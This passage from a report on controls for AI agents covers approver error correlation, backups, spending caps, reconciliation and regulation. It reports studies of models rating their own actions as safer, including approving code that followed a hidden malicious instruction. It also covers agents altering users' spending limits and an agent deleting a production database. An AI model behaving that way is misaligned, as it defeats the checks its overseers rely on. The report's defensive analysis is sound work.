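Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its documentation states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Some customers already do this, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when a session can change production infrastructure. Engineers at two other companies have a person review messages to colleagues. For the database agent, the classifier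 would review actions in staging, and an engineer would approve the deletion of a production table.

### When two approvers miss the same request

If the engineer and the classifier both check a deletion, the benefit depends on how often they miss the same requests. Let m1 and m2 be their miss rates, as before, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both approvers miss exactly the same requests. The share that both miss is

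m1m2 + ρ√(m1(1 − m1)m2(1 − m2)).

The first term is the rate for independent approvers, and the second is the addition from shared errors. If each approver misses 10 per cent:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the first approver's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the two approvers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a second approver that catches 90 per cent of bad requests overall will stop fewer than half of those the first has approved.

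Anthropic does not report a correlation for its tester experiment, but the formula gives a ρ of about 0.09 from its published counts. Out of 1,053 cases, the classifier missed 116 and the testers missed 910, with 110 missed by both.

The low correlation is not reassuring, because the testers caught only six, or 5 per cent, of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The testers missed nearly everything, so the correlation could not have been high. Even if they had missed all 116, ρ would have been only 0.14. A company testing its own approvers should therefore look first at the share of one approver's misses that the other catches.

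A careful reviewer who misses 10 per cent of dangerous commands would add much more protection. The classifier alone misses 11 per cent. Both would miss about 1.1 per cent if their errors were independent, or 5.8 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using a different model as the approver does not guarantee independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models for shared errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

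An approver only answers yes or no, so the relevant measure is how often both models fail on the same request, rather than how often they choose the same wrong answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared failures by having nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

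Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For k models with average correlation ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 provide the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs, barely more than the best single model's 71.8 per cent. Some of the shared errors may come from sentences that people also found ambiguous, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

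Newer models seem no more independent of one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Using a second supplier made little difference, as the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's.

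The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one, whose files anyone can download, was 0.07. If a leading model misses 8 per cent of bad requests, adding a similar model with a correlation of 0.56 leaves 4.8 per cent that both miss. Adding an open-weight model with a correlation of 0.07 leaves 3.6 per cent, even if that model misses 34 per cent on its own, the average error rate of those tested. The weaker model is therefore the better second check on bad requests, but if it is wrong equally often about good ones, it will also refuse a third of those. A company could use it to choose which requests a person reviews, if there are few enough of them.

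The rule for combining answers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. An approval system can let any single refusal stop the action, so that the majority cannot override a lone correct refusal, but this again leads to more false refusals.

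People share errors too, as Citibank's three reviewers did, though perhaps less often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The models were older, and errors in a forecast are not the same as misses by an approver. None of these studies tested approval of payments or database commands, so a company cannot take its own ρ from them, but they do give it good reason not to assume that ρ is zero.

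#### A model that reviews its own action

The simplest automated approver is the agent itself, asked whether the action it just proposed is safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in this role. Each model judged the same action both as a follow-up in the conversation where the action appeared as the model's own work and in a new conversation where a user presented it.

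Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a hidden malicious instruction. In a test involving confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the effect.

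Telling a model that it had written the action produced little bias. The bias came mainly from the conversation's structure and was strongest when the model had actually just produced the action. A company can therefore reduce the bias by sending each proposal to the approver in a new conversation. Auto mode's separate classifier should benefit from this, although Khullar and colleagues did not test it.

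These results also affect how a company should test an approver. A model may perform better on a fixed set of bad payments written by other people than on payments it proposed itself.

Running the approver in a fresh conversation does not remove errors that come from shared training. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded another, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. If both chose the same wrong answer, the grader marked it correct. Similarly, if the agent and the approver both mistake a forged letterhead for a real one, the approver will find nothing wrong with the payment.

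### Whether a model can count as the second party

The argument for counting a model as the second party is that it stays attentive and is easier to test. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout a session, while the testers' rate was much lower late in a session. A company can also keep the agent's persuasive summary out of everything a model reads, which is harder with a colleague in the same office. And it can test a model on 1,000 planted errors in an afternoon, whereas planting 100 among Lindqvist's real requests would take about a year.

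A model does not tire, but it can still give different answers to the same request, as Jing found by repeating the request to each model several times. If a model makes a consistent error, it may affect every payment of a certain kind until someone finds it.

A shared supplier also links the agent and the approver. Claude Code's agent and its default classifier both come from Anthropic, so one flawed update could affect both. If the default classifier model is unavailable, Claude Code normally falls back on the model running the session, so the same model proposes and approves actions. Recent versions let the user choose a different classifier model. The evidence above suggests that changing only the supplier would add less independence than a buyer might expect.

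The lack of personal liability is harder to fix. Banks could accept the RGL250's unidentified clerks because two named officers were accountable for each payment. If a model replaces those officers, nobody in the sequence risks anything by approving. The company can make a named person accountable for the model's catch rate, but that person has not examined the payment and cannot explain why it looked correct. Vorwerck reports Kunsman's view that "you're still responsible for what happens".

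An approver must not be under the control of anyone who took part in the request, and this is the easiest requirement to test. Suppose Okafor runs a Claude Code agent in auto mode, where a classifier can block the agent's actions. Unless an administrator has restricted her, she can switch the mode off with a keystroke, and her own messages can lift many of the blocks. The classifier therefore cannot count as a second party to her request. It works as intended, since Anthropic built it to protect users from their agents. A company that also wants protection from Okafor needs an approver on its own servers, with instructions that no one person can change.

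Such an approver could reasonably stand in for a second person on payments whose loss the company can absorb. For larger risks, it is better to let the model refuse a payment but not authorise it alone. Suppose one in 50 payments of $18,400 to a changed account is wrong. If the model misses 11 per cent of the wrong ones, as the classifier did with commands, the expected loss per payment after its check is about $40. Adding a review by Lindqvist, who misses 10 per cent and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's, reduces that to about $21, which justifies a $5 review. A reviewer who catches only 5 per cent of the model's misses, as Anthropic's testers did, saves about $2, less than the review costs. To keep the correlation low, the screen should hide the model's verdict from Lindqvist until he has recorded his own.

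## Delays, undo, spending limits and reconciliation

Lindqvist and an automated approver will both miss some bad actions, and no person sees most of the water company's payments before the money leaves. So the company also needs to limit the damage from bad actions that get through. A delay helps only if someone notices the bad action and cancels it before the delay ends.

### Railway's delayed deletion

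A delayed deletion, or "soft delete", removes data from use immediately but erases it only after a set period, during which someone with the right permission can restore it. When an agent deleted the PocketOS database, Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but not those made through its API, the interface that other programs use. Abdelwahab explains that customers' deployment scripts relied on the API to run commands immediately.

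Railway changed the API within a week, so every deletion by any route now waits 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups. With this delay, Crane could have undone the Friday deletion himself on Saturday instead of waiting for Railway to recover the data.

Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward", which is true of that command. But an agent that logs in to the database directly can still empty a table or overwrite every customer's phone number, and a delay on deleting the volume would not undo either. He also doesn't say whether an account-wide token could end the delay early.

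A delay also postpones the benefit of a legitimate deletion. If the database agent removes old logs because the disk is nearly full, a soft delete may free no space for two days. Someone must then be able to skip the delay, and that should be an engineer rather than the agent.

### How long an undo window must last

An undo window works only if

undo window > time to detect + time to respond.

Suppose the agent deletes a table at 6 pm on Friday and the engineer next checks the database at 9 am on Monday, 63 hours later. A 48-hour undo window would have closed on Sunday evening. If the engineer needs two hours to respond, the window has to last more than 65 hours, or 89 if Monday is a holiday. A seven-day window would cover both cases. Alternatively, the company could alert an on-call engineer to every production deletion, and 48 hours would then be ample if the engineer reads the alert.

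The time to detect should be the longest plausible time, because an average understates how long it takes to notice a mistake made over a weekend. If someone deletes a table that accountants use only at the end of the year, the loss could go unnoticed for months, and the company would need a backup to restore it.

### Backups under separate credentials

A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent cannot delete it. Let B be the set of permissions that allow someone to delete backups, shorten how long the system keeps them, or destroy the key that decrypts them. If R(a) is everything that agent a can reach, as before, the company needs

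R(a) ∩ B = ∅.

Backups should be in a separate account whose credentials no production system holds. The program that makes the backups should be able to add copies but not remove them. The agent should not control the backup schedule either, since it could stop new backups and the old ones would eventually expire.

The company must also keep backups for longer than it takes to detect and respond to an error. Suppose it keeps nightly copies for 14 days, and the agent corrupts the supplier addresses. If nobody notices for three weeks, every remaining copy contains the corrupted addresses. Keeping one copy a month for a year would preserve an older version at little cost, although restoring it would lose any later changes. Engineers should practise restoring backups, because the time a restore takes is part of the response time.

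### Holding payments before they leave

A company cannot restore a payment from a backup, but it can create an undo window before the money leaves. In a payment hold, the executor accepts an approved payment and waits, perhaps for 24 hours, before instructing the bank. During that time, anyone in the finance department can cancel the payment, but any change to it requires a new approval.

A hold helps only if someone might learn something new before it ends. When the company is about to pay the pump supplier at a new account, the policy gate could notify the supplier using the contact details on file before the change. A supplier that never changed banks would have a day to object. The undo-window rule applies here too, so the hold should last one working day rather than 24 hours, because a 24-hour hold placed on Friday evening would end on Saturday. The delay does little harm when the invoice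 is due in 30 days.

In escrow, a third party holds the money and releases it only when agreed conditions are met, such as delivery of the pumps. This protects the company from a supplier that never delivers. But if the invoice agent confirms delivery, a mistaken confirmation releases the money.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a fault in non-AI software at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, showed how fast automated losses can accumulate when nothing stops them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, explains what went wrong.

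Knight Capital's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second technician to check. On that server, new orders activated an old function that no longer tracked how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

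Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, so if they grew at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit within the first second.

Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen when the market opened. The screen did not show the limits or raise an alert, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

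Knight also had no written procedure for responding to such a fault. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading, then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

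An invoice agent is unlikely to lose money at that rate, because it pays bills rather than trading. But its company could easily make the same mistake of displaying a limit on a screen without enforcing it automatically. Knight knew how to do better, since it had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

### Calculating the largest loss

If the executor refuses any payment that would exceed an hourly cap, the company can calculate the most it could lose before someone intervenes:

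largest loss = hourly cap × (hours to detect + hours to respond).

Suppose the water company lets agent A spend up to $10,000 an hour without human approval, and staff need two hours to respond after they notice a problem. The $18,400 pump invoice exceeds this limit, so a person would still have to approve it.

| How often the company reconciles | Longest time to detect | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
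| Once a week | 168 hours | $1,700,000 |
| Once a day | 24 hours | $260,000 |
| Once an hour | 1 hour | $30,000 |
| Every five minutes | 5 minutes | About $20,800 |

Moving from daily to hourly reconciliation saves far more than moving from hourly to every five minutes, because with hourly checks most of the loss already occurs during the two-hour response. If software stopped the payments within a minute of an hourly check, the largest loss would be about $10,200.

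Daily reconciliation must include weekends. If accountants reconcile only on working days, a fault that begins just after Friday's check can run for 72 hours, and the largest loss rises to $740,000. The cap, like the refund total, should cover a rolling period, because a cap that resets on the hour would let a 26-hour fault cost $270,000.

The company could instead limit the total that nobody has reconciled yet. Popov calculates in *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?* that an agent buying advertising on an untested plan at $1,000 an hour will have committed $48,000 by the time the first sales results arrive two days later. He proposes a fixed allowance that the agent cannot exceed until the evidence arrives. For agent A, the company might allow $30,000 of unreconciled payments and restore the allowance as an accountant confirms each payment. If the accountant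 is late, payments stop once the allowance is used up, whereas under an hourly cap the possible loss would keep growing.

#### Making the cap hold

The simplest spending cap is the balance of a separate bank account. The treasury department could put enough for the day's expected payments into an account with no overdraft and give the executor access to no other money. This also limits the damage from a single transfer, which monitoring can't catch in time. Finder's *What happens to your money* reports that in February 2026 a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send someone a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it held, about $250,000 by its own account. Finder also reports that Robinhood requires a separately funded account for customers' trading agents, and that Coinbase provides an isolated one with limits on capital and trade size.

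Spending caps in software can fail because of ordinary bugs. *Concordat* (2026) describes a program that divides a budget between agents. An early version let an agent increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative amount. It also let agents continue after they had used up their dollar budget. Both faults are now fixed. A company could find similar ones by setting a $1 cap on a test system and trying to spend $2.

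A cap can also stop an agent halfway through a task. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that if the cap is a usage limit, the money already spent on the task may be wasted. Stopping a payment run after 12 of 20 suppliers does little harm, since the other eight can wait, but stopping a database change halfway could leave some tables in the old format and others in the new one. The executor should therefore run such a change as one unit that either finishes or leaves everything as it was.

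### Stopping the agent

A company can program the executor to stop all payments when the agent reaches its spending limit, when an invoice appears twice, or when the bank reports a payment that nobody approved. The stop should revoke the executor's access to the bank and cancel pending payments. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because it may not comply and other agents may be carrying out its earlier requests.

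The Knight case suggests disconnecting the agent before looking for the cause. Any member of the finance team should be able to trigger the stop, since a mistaken one usually causes only a delay. Restarting is riskier and should require a second person. The company also needs another way to pay urgent bills while the agent is stopped, or staff will hesitate to stop it.

Some US banks are limiting how long agents can keep working and planning how to continue operating if they have to shut one down, according to an unnamed source in a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*.

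It is unclear how many banks could stop an agent today. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* reports a survey of 230 US bankers from the first half of 2026. When asked in which area of AI risk their institution was least prepared, 34 per cent chose procedures for shutting down a model and 38 per cent chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline overstates this result, because a bank can have a working control even in the area where it is least prepared.

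### Reconciling with evidence the agent cannot write

The loss cap and the undo window both depend on how soon someone detects a problem through reconciliation. Suppose agent A sends $18,400 to the wrong account and reports that it paid the pump supplier. If the ledger entry is based on that report, comparing the ledger with the report won't reveal the error. The bank's statement shows which account received the money, and the agent cannot edit the bank's copy.

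The accountant or the matching software should get the statement directly from the bank. A file the agent downloaded is weaker evidence because the agent could have changed it. The US banks in the Reuters report are separating activity records from their agents for the same reason.

When agents make payments, it helps to compare the approvals the gate issued, the instructions the executor sent, and the payments on the bank statement.

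| Approved | Sent by the executor | On the bank statement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The bank rejected the payment or has not processed it yet |
| Yes | Once | Twice | The bank processed a duplicate |
| No | Yes | Yes | The executor failed to check for an approval |
| No | No | Yes | Someone paid without using the executor |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, with a different account | Something changed the payment after approval |

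This matching needs little judgement, so software can do it every few minutes if the bank provides the data. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking a similar check to compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. But the lists must be complete. If the company's log lost records when several programs wrote to it at the same time, as Jing's did, legitimate payments would look unapproved.

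All three lists will agree even if Lindqvist approved a payment to a fraudster's account. To find that error, the company needs evidence from the supplier, such as a monthly statement of unpaid invoices. This could take 30 days, during which an agent limited only by the $10,000 hourly cap could lose up to $7.2 million. The company should set a much lower cap for payments to recently added or changed accounts. A cap of $20,000 in any seven days would limit the loss over those 30 days to $100,000.

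Reconciliation can also catch overcharging. The *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) recorded 141 cases in which agents fell for a dishonest charge. In 112 of those cases, the agent paid twice for the same thing or paid more than the listed price. Software can detect both by checking each charge against earlier receipts and the price list, preferably before the agent pays.

Even the best models in that benchmark could make enough payment errors to justify these controls. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks, and none of them made a payment or budget error. But by the 3/n rule of thumb, no errors in 80 tasks is consistent with an error rate of nearly 4 per cent. At that rate, about 36 of the 958 unreviewed payments each day would be wrong. Results also varied between models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine requests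 to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused them all.

#### Reconciling a database

For a database, one way to create independent evidence is to predict how many rows a table should contain:

rows today = rows yesterday + rows added − rows deleted.

Suppose a customer table had 2,000,000 rows yesterday, and the log shows 1,200 additions and 300 deletions since then. The table should now have 2,000,900. If it has 1,640,900, then 360,000 rows have disappeared without a record. The log has to come from the executor or the database, and yesterday's count has to be stored where the agent cannot change it.

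The company can catch changed values, which row counts miss, by computing a digest of the columns that rarely change, such as suppliers' bank accounts, and comparing it with a digest of the same columns in the last backup. Any difference should match an approved change.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

A spending cap limits losses but doesn't compensate anyone for them. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding money and paying compensation when someone hires an agent. For a job such as writing a report, the customer puts the fee in escrow, and the provider receives it only if the work meets the agreed terms.

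That is not enough if the agent handles the customer's money, because the customer could lose far more than the fee. The proposal adds an underwriter, which accepts the risk of a loss in return for a premium. In one example, a customer wants an agent to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars.

1. The customer and the provider sign an agreement, and the customer puts a $2 fee in escrow.
2. The underwriter sets a premium of $0.20 and asks the provider to deposit $1 as collateral.
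3. After the customer pays the premium, the provider deposits the collateral and the required parties approve, the system releases the $10.
4. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
5. An evaluator compares the result with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed, the customer gets the fee back and can claim a covered loss from the underwriter, up to a limit.

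If the customer declines the cover or the provider refuses to deposit collateral, the job can continue only if the customer signs a statement accepting the full risk.

When a customer's own agent requests the release of money, a second party, either the customer or the underwriter, must approve it. Unlike an automated approver, an underwriter has to pay for its mistakes, which restores some of the fear of consequences that segregation of duties relies on.

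The receipt is the weak point because the agent submits it. If the evaluator accepts a forged receipt, the provider gets its fee and the customer may have trouble making a claim. The evaluator should therefore get the record from the bank.

Hua and colleagues tested the proposal only in a simulation of 5,000 transactions, and did not base its average failure rate of 15 per cent on real data. When the premium equalled the underwriter's expected loss, customers bought cover for 45 per cent of transactions and their losses fell by 61 per cent. At twice that premium, they bought cover for 13 per cent and their losses fell by 24 per cent. These reductions do not account for the premiums customers paid, so their net gains were smaller.

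The underwriter became insolvent at the lower premium. That could be chance, since a premium equal to the expected loss should break even on average. Misjudging the risk is a larger danger. When the underwriter missed every sign of risk, cover became cheap, customers bought it for 82 per cent of transactions, and the underwriter's deficit grew from about $1,400 to $67,500. Hua and colleagues conclude that estimating risk is the main obstacle. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Chandler Fang, a co-author who founded the AI company T54, calls the paper a "first step". *RAILS* (2026), a later proposal, would have a separate system decide what each party is owed and use standards of this kind to carry out the decision.

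Little compensation is available today. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes American Express as the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. The Agentic Risk Standard would not easily fit the water company's own invoice agent, because there is no outside provider to deposit collateral. The standard's rules also cover only financial losses, so they would not cover a deleted table.

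### Where these controls fail

An instant payment reaches its recipient within seconds, and a fraudster can move the money on before anyone reads an alert, so a hold has to come before the payment. The company should not count on its bank for a refund, because under US law a business's payment order generally binds it if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the payment, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. If a payment is too urgent to hold, someone should review it before it is sent.

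Nobody can undo the disclosure of data. If the database agent sends customer records to an outsider, restoring the database doesn't remove the outsider's copy, and a spending cap doesn't detect the loss. The company could limit how many records leave each hour. With a limit of 500, daily checks and two hours to respond, at most 13,000 records could get out before the company stops the agent. But disclosing a single password or medical file may cause serious harm, so even small exports of sensitive data need approval beforehand.

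These limits fail if the agent can change them. *I-HITL* (2026) tests whether agents that manage cryptocurrency wallets will alter the spending limits their users have set. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing limits as close to the wallet as possible. For the water company, that means in the executor or at the bank. Raising a cap, shortening a hold or restarting a stopped agent should, like a payment, need approval from someone who does not control the agent.

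Suppose an agent's token can delete both the production data and its backups, and each deletion takes effect after 48 hours. If the agent deletes both on Friday evening, both will be gone before anyone checks on Monday. The backups need a longer delay than the data, and they should be in an account that the agent's token cannot access.

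## What law, auditors and official guidance require

Some official texts on agents and approvals are binding rules, and companies that break them can face penalties. Others are supervisory expectations, which are a regulator's published view of good practice. They are not law, but inspectors can raise them with a bank. Still others are voluntary guidance, though an auditor or a court may treat it as evidence of what careful companies do.

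The texts also require different things. Human oversight means that a person can watch the system and step in. Approval means that someone agrees before an action runs. Segregation of duties also requires the approver to be independent of whoever proposed the action. If Okafor tells agent A to pay a bill and then clicks "approve", she has provided oversight and approval but not segregation of duties, because nobody else has checked her decision.

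### US internal-control law

The Securities Exchange Act is the US statute that comes closest to requiring segregation of duties. Since 1977, section 13(b)(2)(B) has required companies with US-registered securities to keep internal accounting controls. These must give reasonable assurance that transactions are "executed in accordance with management's general or specific authorization", that access to assets is authorised in the same way, that transactions are properly recorded, and that records are compared with actual assets at reasonable intervals. These requirements correspond closely to the four duties, but the Act doesn't require different people to perform them.

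Authorisation under the Act can be "general or specific", so the Act appears to let agent A pay suppliers within a mandate, even if no person sees the individual payments. A mandate to pay established suppliers up to $20,000 this week is a general authorisation, while Lindqvist's single-use approval of the $18,400 pump payment is a specific one.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to give its own opinion, though smaller companies and some newly listed ones are exempt. The rule on segregation of duties comes from the framework that management uses for its assessment, not from the text of Section 404. Management usually uses the *Internal Control – Integrated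 Framework* from COSO, a committee of accounting bodies. Under that framework, management should separate incompatible duties, or find alternative controls where separation is impractical.

Auditors do the section 404(b) work under AS 2201, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The standard notes that a small company may have too few accounting staff to segregate duties and may rely on other controls. It requires the auditor to test whether a control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has "the necessary authority and competence". The PCAOB adopted this wording in 2007, with people in mind. An auditor can easily apply it to Lindqvist, but it is unclear how to apply it to a language model.

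Section 404 covers only financial reporting. A company has a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. If the water company's auditor treats $2 million as material, it would take 109 wrong payments of $18,400 to reach that amount. An agent that deletes a table of customers' phone numbers may not affect the accounts at all, so a company could pass its section 404 audit without any effective control over its database agent.

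### NIST's controls and the unfinished overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must choose their controls from it, and other organisations can use it voluntarily.

NIST control AC-5, "Separation of Duties", requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". The organisation decides which duties to list, so AC-5 does not automatically require it to separate proposing a payment from approving it. NIST includes AC-5 in its standard sets of controls for moderate-impact and high-impact systems.

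AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", is closer to the approvals in this report's examples. It requires a system to enforce dual authorisation, meaning approval by two authorised people, for privileged commands or other actions the organisation selects. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. But none of the standard sets includes it, so an agency has to decide to add it.

Both controls refer to individuals. The catalogue's glossary defines a user as an individual or a process acting on an individual's behalf, which suggests that "individual" means a person. On that reading, approval by two agents would not satisfy AC-3(2).

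NIST could settle the matter in an overlay, a document that adapts the catalogue to one type of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can modify a control, add guidance or fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank. An overlay for agents could, for example, list deleting production data as an action that needs dual authorisation.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as "proposed use cases". The only overlay outline available covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications. The October update mainly renamed the project, because an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

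### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), "disregard, override or reverse the output", and stop the system. These general provisions do not require the overseer to be independent of the person using the system.

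When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act bars any action on the match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

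Even this is dual authorisation rather than full segregation of duties. The Act's preamble allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system. It also suggests that a log of the two separate verifications may be enough, but such a log would not show how carefully either person checked the match.

Article 14 will probably not apply to agent A, because the Act does not list paying invoices as a high-risk use. The list does include safety components in the supply of water. If the water company's database agent could change the settings for chlorine levels, for instance, the company would need legal advice on whether the agent falls under the Act.

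These duties will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028.

EU banks and insurers already face a more specific rule, which is much closer to segregation of duties than Article 14 is. The detailed rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, require them to keep the function that approves a system change independent of the functions that request and carry it out. It would be hard to reconcile this requirement with a bank's database agent that proposed, approved and made the same change.

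### Guidance from six cyber agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the most explicit advice on segregating agents' duties, but it is voluntary. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May, together with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

It advises developers to "codify separation of duties" by giving agents roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, with clear boundaries between roles and an expiry date on any delegated permission. These roles divide agents by what they can do, so an organisation that created all three would still need to decide who approves the Actuator's actions and who controls that approver.

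The agencies recommend "multi agent approval for moderate stakes actions" and, for high-stakes actions, a human approver as well as agreement among agents. Agreement among agents may provide less assurance than it appears to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The errors of leading models from different companies have an average correlation of 0.42. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones by the formula for effective votes.

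Under a separate list on human approval, organisations should "prevent agents from autonomously executing high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need that approval. The list gives deleting critical records as an example of an action that needs a checkpoint. Any request to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed it.

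One of the document's scenarios closely resembles an accounts payable process. A procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and the organisation checked its permissions only when it deployed the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. Because the actions appear under a trusted agent's name, the logs look legitimate and nobody notices for some time.

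The agencies also recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this strictly would let an agent draft invoices but not release payments, and would rarely need the advice about high-stakes approvals. The document's disclaimer describes it as general material, not legal advice.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched its own voluntary framework at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from its digital ministry, MDDI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA published the current version, 1.5, as *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

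IMDA advises organisations to define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". These cover high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making payments, and unusual behaviour. Users may also set their own limits, such as requiring their approval for any purchase above a certain amount. If the approval system fails or nobody is available to answer, the action should not run.

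The framework's advice on oversight does not require anyone other than the person who gave the agent its task to approve its actions. In one of its case studies, engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use a coding agent called CodeBuddy and approve its actions themselves. Their approval of a shell command can be permanent for that project or command. This arrangement may suit programming, but a finance department that copied it would let Okafor approve her own agent's payments.

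IMDA recognises that approvers can become careless and recommends auditing them. It suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it proves little on its own, as with Claude Code's 97 per cent approval rate. Response times are more informative. If Lindqvist approves a payment four seconds after opening it, he cannot have compared it with the order, the delivery note and the supplier's confirmation.

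Another case study shows how a company can turn the advice into rules. Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles the safest 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent has no role in the last 10 per cent, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. This account comes from Dayos, which doesn't report how many errors the engineers catch.

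### SAFR and Singapore's financial regulator

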